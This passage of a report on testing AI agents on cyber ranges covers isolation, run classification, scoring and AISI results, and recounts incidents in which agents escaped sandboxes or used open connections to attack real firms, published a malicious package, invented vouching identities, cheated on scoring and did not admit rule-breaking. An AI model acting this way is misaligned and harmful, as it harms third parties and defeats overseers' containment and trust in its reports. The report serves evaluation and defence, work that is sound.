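3. *Fix everything else.* Use snapshots, recorded software versions and seeded activity, and run the scripted attack before each round.
4. *Plan for publication before the first test.* Build the held-out variant, choose the auditors and decide when the design can become public.
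5. *Link the versions.* After any change to the network or the scoring, run at least one earlier model again.

The published report should then disclose:

- the range's version, the date of its last patches and the dates of the tests
- the agent's starting position, instructions, tools and internet access, including any approved sites
- the exact model, harness and token budget
- how the evaluators reset the range, and anything that differed between runs
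- the simulated users and defenders, including the version of any model that controlled them
- the number of runs, with every excluded run and the reason for excluding it
- known faults, unintended routes and changes since earlier tests
- who had access to the range or its solutions beforehand, what remains secret and who has checked it.

Excluding runs can change a result considerably. Liu and colleagues disclosed that they left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons. That choice may be reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but the refusals would count as failures in a test of what an ordinary user could get it to do.

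## Isolating the range and running the agents

On a cyber range, evaluators instruct an agent to break into computers, usually with the developer's misuse filters turned off. Only the range's boundary keeps the attack away from other people's systems. Within nine days in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents under test had acted against real organisations on the internet. Of the three, only AISI had intended its agents to have open internet access.

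### What the boundary consists of

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for the outside companies that test its unreleased models. By default, a test should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model. The key that authorises use of the model stays outside the test environment. One way to arrange this is to run the harness on a separate machine that passes commands into the range and text back out, so that no machine inside needs a connection to the model.

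Evaluators should test the range's isolation from every host before each evaluation. In the pump firm's range, they would try to reach anything outside it from both the design server and the attacker's machine, since the agent may control both by the end.

Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox (the sealed environment), first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise this test closely, with the internet off and ideally inside a second sandbox. The test needs many attempts to be informative. If an agent escaped in one run in 1,000, ten rehearsals would have a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a programme of 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one escape.

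Each run needs its own credentials, which should work nowhere else. The fictional company also needs a name and web address that belong to nobody else. Internet standards reserve endings such as .test and .example for this kind of use, but these endings may reveal to the agent that it is in a test. Evaluators who want an ordinary-looking address can register one. They should also check the email addresses and software packages mentioned in the range's documents.

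A monitor outside the agent's reach has to watch the run and be able to end it. Anthropic asks for a monitor that is given the permitted scope and follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. Anthropic (2026) later tested monitors that rely on the model's reasoning alone and found that they would have missed its most worrying incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

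### What failed in 2026

OpenAI's agents did the most damage, while attempting ExploitGym, which tests finding and exploiting software flaws and is not a network range. They could install software through an internal package service shared by many runs, and on 8 July they escaped through it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

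On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the service. Staff took it offline, fixed the faults they had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The June decision was therefore outside the scope of their 91-page study. OpenAI's plans now include tighter network controls, several independent layers of containment, regular security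 tests and a central team for incidents.

Anthropic's models did not have to escape, because the connection was already open. Irregular had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left them connected to the internet although the evaluators told Claude that they were not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed:

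- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

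By then, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic has withdrawn its July assessment that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which it had made because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model to notice that it has left the range. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models until its partners had adopted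 the new rules, and added a monitor that can block an action before it runs.

Similar incidents occurred when Irregular tested other developers' models. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target, again in a test that was supposed to be offline. Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards, and told OpenAI of related incidents involving other labs. Irregular's tests of models from Meta and Google also led to incidents.

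At AISI, the agents could reach the internet without breaking any barrier, because AISI had deliberately left access open. Virtual machines kept them away from the institute's other systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5 (out of its 43) and one used GPT-5.6 Sol (out of its 35). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

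The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, through general monitoring of data leaving the institute, and ended the runs within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agents to treat the task as unsolvable within the scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It is now building finer network controls and live monitoring, and it requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

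### Internet access on or off

An agent without internet access cannot download tools as a real attacker would or look up recently published security flaws, so an offline test may underestimate what it can do. AISI left the connection open for this reason, but its incident report does not compare success rates with and without internet access, so it is unclear how much access helps.

The incidents show that internet access also affects the results. One of AISI's agents left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Resetting the range could not remove these, so later runs started from a different state than earlier ones. OpenAI's agents did the same through the shared package service, which did not require the internet. A reset therefore has to cover everything an agent can write to, including services outside the range.

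A list of approved websites only partly solves the problem. Evaluators would probably approve GitHub and PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, because agents get tools there. But Mythos 5 used these same sites when it tried to plant malicious code in AISI's test and when it published its package in Anthropic's test. The controls would have to allow downloads and block uploads, messages and new accounts.

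It is safer to copy the tools and documentation into the range beforehand. If the claim is about companies that are slow to install patches, evaluators can include recent descriptions of security flaws. Each run should get its own copy, with no connection to the original source. This takes some preparation, and an agent may still need a tool that the evaluators didn't anticipate.

AISI ran every Zero Energy test without internet access, and two models still solved the range. Solving a range offline is, if anything, more impressive, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with a tool it couldn't download. Evaluators who need to rule out a capability could give a failed agent the tools it tried to download and run it again. An open internet connection would be hard to justify for most range tests. Anthropic allows one for its unreleased models only after working out with the evaluator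 whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

Real criminals deceive strangers and attack their software to reach a target, but no lawful test can let an agent do either. Evaluators who want to test those methods have to simulate the strangers and their software inside the range.

### Preparing and starting a run

Evaluators first restore the network from its snapshot and issue new credentials for the run. A health check then repeats the builders' basic tests of services and logins and confirms that the monitor is receiving data. Evaluators also check the outer boundary at this stage. AISI has released Inspect Cyber, an open-source package for building CTF and range tests, so evaluators do not have to write all the supporting software themselves.

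Someone also has to confirm that the task is solvable, because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for solutions outside the range. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an accidentally unsolvable test in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Nobody can confirm that a range without a planted attack path is solvable, so such a range needs especially strong isolation.

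Every model should receive the same instructions, including what it may attack, what it may do and where the network ends. In its July test, AISI named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not say how agents could use the internet. Anthropic recommends writing limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the internet is unavailable. If someone has left a connection open, the order still applies, but the false claim gives the agent a reason to think that whatever it finds is part of the exercise.

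Stating clear limits probably helps, but it doesn't replace a barrier. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident and added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Evaluators can state the scope as a block of network addresses, which sets the limit without revealing which hosts matter.

The harness should also let the agent end the run. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

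### Limits, safeguards and logs

A token budget gives each model the same amount of text to work with, while a time limit mostly penalises slow models. A 24-hour limit would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. The time limit should therefore be generous and serve mainly to end stalled runs. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the monitor must be able to stop a run at night without waiting for a person.

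Evaluators switch off the developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, to measure what a model is capable of, and leave them on to measure what an ordinary customer could do with it. Results from one setting are little evidence of what would happen in the other. Switching the classifiers off also removes a layer of containment. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

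Besides the transcript, host records and network traffic, the logs should record which runs could reach the internet, which would have made Anthropic's search for incidents much easier. Asking the model what it did is not enough, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to breaking the rules and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Before publishing capability results, AISI's staff read transcripts themselves to check that cheating has not inflated the scores.

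### Refusals and broken runs

A run can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, so before seeing any results, evaluators need rules for classifying how runs end.

| How the run ended | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The agent reached the objective within the scope | Success |
| The agent gave up or used its whole budget | Failure of ability |
| The agent broke a host that it needed | Failure of ability |
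| The model refused to attack | Refusal, reported separately |
| The agent stopped because it thought it had left the range | Reported separately, after a check of the boundary |
| A host or the model's service failed by itself | Infrastructure fault |
| The agent left the permitted scope | Run ended, with no credit for what it gained that way |

An agent's own attack can crash a server, so evaluators have to read the logs to distinguish such a crash from an infrastructure fault. A model may also explore the network and then refuse to use a stolen password. Its progress up to that point shows some of its ability but doesn't show whether it could complete the later stages. The model may refuse even with the classifiers switched off, because it still has its safety training. Evaluators can ask the developer for a version that refuses less. If they reword the instructions instead, they should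 do so for every model.

Suppose a model attempts the pump firm's range 20 times, with nine successes, six failures of ability, three refusals and two infrastructure faults. Its success rate is 60% if evaluators count only the runs that tested its ability. The rate is 50% if they also count refusals as failures, because an ordinary user would have got nothing from those runs, and 45% if they count the faults as failures too. A report that gives all four counts lets readers calculate the rate that fits their question.

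Excluding runs interrupted by infrastructure faults can itself bias the measured success rate, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted and failed runs are often the longest. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and its successes take 15 hours while its failures take 60. If the equipment has a 1% chance of breaking down each hour, 86% of the would-be successes finish but only 55% of the would-be failures do. The success rate among completed runs is then 61% instead of 50%. Replacing each interrupted run with a new one gives the same inflated figure. Evaluators can avoid the bias by saving the network and the agent's history together at regular intervals and resuming from the last save after a fault.

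## Scoring: milestones or full compromise

A success rate doesn't show how far the failed runs got. On the pump firm's network, an agent that never gets past the web server and one that stops a single command short of the drawings both count as failures. Evaluators can show this progress by giving credit for milestones, but a milestone score can make the same runs look much better or worse than the success rate does.

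### What each measure answers

| Measure | Question it answers | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | How much of the expected route did the agent cover? | The designers decide what counts as a step |
| Hosts controlled | How far did the intrusion spread? | One domain controller can matter more than ten workstations |
| Furthest stage | Where did the agent get stuck? | A single lucky run can set the score |
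| Full compromise | How often does one run reach the objective? | All failures look alike |
| Success in at least one of *k* runs | Would an attacker with *k* tries succeed? | The failed tries seem to cost nothing |

Evaluators often call the last measure pass@k. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3, that is 66% for three runs and 97% for ten. The chance that all *k* runs succeed, sometimes written pass^k, is *p*^*k*, or 2.7% for three runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on ability and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Pass@k is useful when an attacker can retry unnoticed, because one success is enough, but the single-run rate is the better guide if the first failure alerts a security team.

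When evaluators have more than *k* runs, putting the observed rate into the formula tends to give too low a result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead calculates the share of all possible choices of *k* runs that include at least one success. With three successes in ten runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 35 of them contain no success. The estimate is 1 − 35/120, or 71%.

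The names of these measures vary between papers. Liu and colleagues report "Pass@3 (Avg.)", the average over three runs, and "Pass@3 (Max)", which most others call pass@3. On their ranges, GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7% but scored 43.9% on the Max measure, so a reader who confused the two could mistake a change of measure for progress.

### Why averages and completion differ

Take the earlier example of 32 independent steps with one try at each, so that a run ends at the first failure.

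| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Full compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the average number of steps completed less than doubles, while the completion rate almost quadruples. Two agents can have the same average and very different completion rates. An agent that always stops after step 16 averages 16 steps, and so does one that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the others.

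AISI's April results show the difference between scoring by milestones and by full compromise. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and finished 3 of its 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. If the finished runs got credit for every step, Mythos Preview's other seven runs averaged about 18, so most of the gap between the two models' averages came from the three finished runs.

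The steps in an intrusion affect one another. An agent that ignores the pump firm's help page will have trouble much later, and getting one administrator's password may complete several steps at once.

Steps also differ in difficulty. An agent might always succeed at 31 of the 32 steps but manage the remaining one only once in ten tries. It would complete 10% of its runs wherever that step came, but it would average 10.4 steps if the hard step were the ninth and 31.1 if it were the last. With the hard step ninth, nine runs in ten would provide no information about steps 10 to 32, although the agent can do all of them. Mythos Preview may have been in this position on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range.

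### For and against milestones

Milestones are most useful before any model can finish. In preliminary tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, no agent gained full control of any of the ten main challenges, so every model would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure. The models' checkpoint scores ranged from 5% to 35%. The transcripts also showed that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions, and that some got an ordinary user's access and then searched for the flag without trying to gain more rights. Developers can learn much more from these details than from a score of zero. Ghanem suggested using automatic graders to summarise such bottlenecks when evaluators have hundreds or thousands of runs.

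The number of milestones is largely arbitrary, however. AISI divides an attack on a whole network into 32 steps, while *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) uses eleven milestones for attacks on single containers. Completing half the steps in one test is therefore not comparable to completing half in another. Weights can be arbitrary too. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), exploiting single flaws makes up 30% of the overall score and complete attack chains 20%. Swapping those weights would be just as reasonable and might change the ranking.

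Milestones also tend to reward agents for following the designers' route. Suppose the pump firm's range has six milestones:

1. a foothold on the web server
2. administrator's rights there
3. the service account's password
4. the workstation's password
5. control of the workstation
6. the drawings

An agent that found a way straight from the web server to the workstation might get four out of six despite reaching the objective. A range without a planted path, such as Zero Energy, has no expected route from which to define milestones.

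Some milestones are harmful even if the agent never reaches its objective. A real attacker who controlled the file server, for example, could encrypt its contents without reaching the drawings. Another objection, that an agent that completes 31 of 32 steps has stolen nothing, therefore holds only if the objective is the only harm that matters. Evaluators should report harmful milestones separately, not as a fraction of another attack.

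### Better milestones

A milestone should be an effect that a program can confirm on the machines, whatever commands the agent used. For example, the range can create a file with random contents before each run and make it readable only by an administrator. An agent that submits the contents has almost certainly had administrator rights. Liu and colleagues use marker files on each host in a similar way. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which tests agents on office work, also fails any run that makes unwanted changes elsewhere. A range could use a similar check to record whether an agent damaged other servers while reaching its objective.

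Some progress leaves no trace on a machine and shows up only in the transcript, such as when the agent connects the name on the help page with a session on the workstation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one model summarise each transcript and another, the judge, award the checkpoints. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the best pair of models scored 0.72 against human graders, close to the 0.78 between the human graders. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, every judge did worse than chance, probably because the summaries had lost or distorted the evidence.

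Fixed checks and model graders seem to err in opposite directions. On web-browsing tasks, *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that, compared with expert graders, fixed rules consistently underestimated success and a model judge usually overestimated it. On a range, a fixed check could miss an unexpected route, and a model grader could accept an agent's false claim. It therefore makes sense to use evidence from the machines to judge whether the agent reached the objective, use model graders for diagnosis, and have people check a sample of the grades.

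If a range has several routes to the objective, Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each. Evaluators could also use an attack graph to score how close the agent came to the objective, whichever route it took. On a live university network, Lin and colleagues awarded points that didn't depend on the route, though they gave testers less credit for flaws they found without exploiting.

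Weighting milestones by human working time makes the step count less important. Suppose an expert needs three hours for the pump firm's first milestone, four for the next four together and five for the last. An agent that stops on the workstation has completed 83% of the milestones but only 58% of the expert's work. Some evidence suggests that this weighting is sensible for AI too. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time an expert needs, though with wide variation. The times themselves are uncertain. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

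### Starting at a later stage

Evaluators can also start some runs beyond the step where agents get stuck. For example, starting Mythos Preview at the edge of Cooling Tower's industrial section would have tested skills that it never got far enough to use in its ordinary runs.

An agent given a prepared start lacks what it would have learned by getting there itself. If it begins on the pump firm's workstation, it has never seen the help page and doesn't know whose session to use. If the evaluators put the name in its instructions, they reveal which clue matters. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, point out that failures from prepared starts can put an upper limit on the risk of the whole attack only if agents would do no better at the same stage in a real attack. The tests can't confirm this.

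The paper also calculates what evaluators can conclude when an agent fails every attempt. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and evaluators want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing all four in sequence is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the result supports that claim for an attacker with up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the result supports the claim for only up to ten attempts. On a range without active defenders, an agent usually keeps its footholds, so the ten-attempt limit is more relevant.

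### Sampling error

Most range results come from about ten runs, so chance can affect them a lot. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show how precisely it estimates the true probability of success. An exact 95% interval shows that precision.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
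| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the lower limit is the true success rate that would give it a 2.5% chance of 3 or more successes, and the upper limit is the rate that would give it a 2.5% chance of 3 or fewer.

The April version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version solved it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview in AISI's results on separate tasks was similarly within the margin of error.

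Zero successes in ten runs are weak evidence that an agent lacks a capability. The result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, and an agent with that rate would have about a 97.5% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten runs. To lower that upper limit to 5%, evaluators would need 72 failures in a row.

Milestones supply more data points but don't solve this problem, because an early mistake in a run affects every later step. With ten runs of 32 steps, evaluators should therefore calculate the margin of error from the ten runs, not from 320 steps. The intervals also cover only chance variation on one network. A 50% average over several ranges could mean that the agent solves every range half the time or half the ranges every time.

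### Scores at different token budgets

A score also depends on when the evaluators stop the run. AISI therefore plots the average number of completed steps against the tokens used. Evaluators can draw the whole curve from one set of runs by giving every run the largest budget and recording when it reaches each milestone. This may not work if the agent knows its budget and paces itself to fit it.

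The shaded bands on AISI's graphs show the range from the worst run to the best, not a confidence interval, so they usually widen as evaluators add runs. The number of runs can also change along a curve. For three of the models, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so a bend in the curve at 10 million could partly reflect which runs continued.

If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is a lower bound. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, despite using as many tokens in total as one run of 100 million. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI said the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different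 setup.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, on its narrow tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, going from 20% to 50% takes six doublings, or 64 times as many tokens. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, then falls, and eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker, but evaluators who want to rule out a capability need to test well beyond it.

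### Ceilings and false successes

Once a model finishes every run, its completion rate can't show further improvement. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100% on Zero Energy, although the newer model needed less than half as much time and money for a typical solution. Time and cost can still distinguish models with perfect scores, as can a smaller token budget. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to estimate how long a task they can handle. A perfect score also doesn't show how much harder a network the model could have compromised. AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

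False successes can distort a score far more than sampling error. METR (2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating did not resolve the difference, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. These were not range tests, but an agent on a range could likewise read the answer from the scoring system or find it in something an earlier run left behind. For each success, evaluators should be able to find the moment in the host logs when the agent obtained the objective.

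### A reporting table

The entries below are for the imaginary model from the previous section, which attempted the pump firm's range 20 times.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Full compromise | 9 of the 15 runs that tested ability (60%, 95% interval 32–84%) |
| Other runs | 3 refusals, 2 infrastructure faults |
| Repeated tries | At least one success in three runs: 96%. Success in all three: 18% |
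| Where failed runs stopped | 4 after the foothold on the web server, 2 on the maintenance workstation |
| Hosts controlled, out of 5 | 4 in each success; 1 in four failures and 3 in two |
| Milestones, weighted by human time | Average of 74% of an expert's 12 hours |
| Token budget | 100 million; successes came between 24 and 81 million |
| Cost per success | $280 ($2,520 for 15 runs) |
| Routes | All 9 successes followed the planted path |
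| Checks on successes | Random marker matched in all 9; a person read all 9 transcripts and found no cheating |

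## Results from government institutes

AISI built The Last Ones, Zero Energy and an industrial range called Cooling Tower. In April 2026, the best model it had tested finished The Last Ones, which is undefended and has a planted path, in 3 of 10 runs. By December, two models had finished Zero Energy, which is hardened and has no planted path, in every completed run. Scores on the three ranges are not directly comparable because an agent faces different obstacles on each.

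### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. The attack on Cooling Tower has seven steps and targets an industrial control system. In both ranges, the attacker starts with network access. AISI acknowledges that it had help building the ranges in a quotation on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

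No model finished Cooling Tower, which has only seven steps, until about a month after the first success on The Last Ones, which has 32.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 steps on average, no run finished |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 runs finished |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | No run finished |
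| About 1 May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 runs finished |
| About 1 May | GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | No run finished |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs finished |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs finished |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs finished |

On average, Opus 4.6 completed about half of a planned attack on a weak network without help, which does not show that it could take over the network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three runs, showing that it could take over such a network, although most of its runs failed.

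GPT-5.5 mattered mainly because it came from a company other than Anthropic. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it also averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level single tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The top two models were close on both kinds of test, which is good evidence that the improvement did not depend on something specific to Anthropic's training. GPT-5.5's change from two successes to three is too small to be meaningful.

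The May results for Mythos Preview come from what AISI calls a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. Mythos Preview therefore has two rather different sets of scores. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the totals for both ranges. AISI was right not to read much into the earlier version's failure on Cooling Tower, since the newer one succeeded there three times.

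Those successes support the claim that a model can sometimes carry an attack from an office network through to industrial controls. But they come from one network that nobody was defending, and operators at a real plant might notice the attack and intervene. AISI said in May that its evidence could not show how these capabilities would perform against defended company systems.

### The July comparison with open-weight models

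AISI next used The Last Ones to estimate how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. It gave each model ten runs with a limit of 100 million tokens, matched it to an older closed model that had got about as far, and counted the months between the two releases. It made the same comparison on 70 single tasks.

Compared with earlier Claude models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both did worse on the range's long attack than on the single tasks, which test separate skills. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the single tasks, but on the range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the single tasks, but on the range it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for cyberattacks even when it was new. AISI treats the range evidence as weaker because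 it has far fewer ranges than single tasks.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI notes that it may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan. Starting some runs at step 12 would help to separate these explanations, since good progress from there would make a missing skill the more likely one.

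A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both came close to completing the whole attack on average. An open-weight model that performed like Opus 4.5 fell far short of that. Comparing open-weight and frontier models helps estimate how long defenders have before a given level of skill becomes freely available. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their scores are probably slightly low.

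### What Zero Energy added

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning its designers worked out how attackers might proceed and chose protections to stop them.

Besides its three Active Directory forests and endpoint protection, the network has a dedicated workstation for administrators, which keeps their credentials off machines that an attacker could reach more easily. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, so an attacker who intercepts it has trouble altering or reading it. Single sign-on lets employees reach several services through one login system. Much of the intrusion at the pump firm relied on habits that these measures discourage, such as leaving a privileged user's session open on a shared workstation. Mathur calls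 Zero Energy "weakly defended", but AISI used that phrase to describe The Last Ones.

The agents started with no login and no hints. Their objective was to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password, which an attacker can reuse as a credential without knowing the password. After its July incident, AISI monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

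| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run as a failure gives that model a success rate of 92%, though with so few runs the true rate could be noticeably lower.

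Higher token limits do not explain the improvement since April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones, where Opus 4.6 got only halfway. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have succeeded under the older limit.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that the two ranges test partly different abilities. In July it was the best model on The Last Ones, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. An agent can follow a planted path almost to the end and still be unable to find a route through a hardened network. A change from failing every attempt to succeeding on every attempt may reflect a smaller change in the models' underlying ability. If every route depends on one difficult discovery, a model that cannot make it will always fail, and a somewhat better model may always succeed.

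AISI reported that both Astra models treated the hardened services as research problems, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, combining findings from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of greater autonomous problem-solving. However, the difference may be partly due to the range. An agent could finish The Last Ones by exploiting weaknesses that experts had put there, so it had less reason to do its own research. Running the Astra models on The Last Ones and reading the transcripts would show whether they work this way when they don't need to.

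According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI also thinks this behaviour supports OpenAI's classification of both models as Critical, though the agents' starting position leaves open whether the behaviour meets the "end-to-end" part of OpenAI's definition.

The results came much sooner than AISI expected. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models completed 80% of the time, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. In December, The Straits Times quoted AISI as saying there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down, which is weaker than evidence that it will continue. The two company ranges cannot measure the rate of progress because nobody knows how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

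### The router fault

AISI intended the agents to start outside the company's network, break into an outward-facing host, and use it to reach the protected systems. A router fault made this stage unnecessary, because an agent that disguised its connections as internal ones could reach the domain controllers directly from its own machine.

AISI describes the result as an unintended position of "assumed compromise". The agents skipped initial access and did not have to relay their attack through a compromised host. They still had no login, so they had to gain every privilege they used.

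AISI's more cautious description is the better one for judging what the models can do elsewhere, because one careless setting in a test network is weak evidence of how often a company's outer defences would have a similar hole. The agents arguably deserve more credit, though. AISI's explanation, quoted by Help Net Security, suggests that they had to notice the weakness and exploit it. Real networks contain mistakes like this, and a test without a planted path is supposed to accept any route that works.

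The fault mainly affects the claim that a model could get into a hardened company from the internet, for which Zero Energy provides almost no evidence. It affects comparisons between models less. The Last Ones also gives the agent network access at the start, so an easier starting point on the newer range doesn't explain the progress from April to December. GPT-5.6 Sol probably ran on the same faulty copy. If so, the fault doesn't explain its failures or the Astra models' successes either.

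### Nobody to respond, and protections switched off

Nobody acted on Zero Energy's alerts, so the agents did not need to avoid detection, and a failed approach used up only tokens and time.

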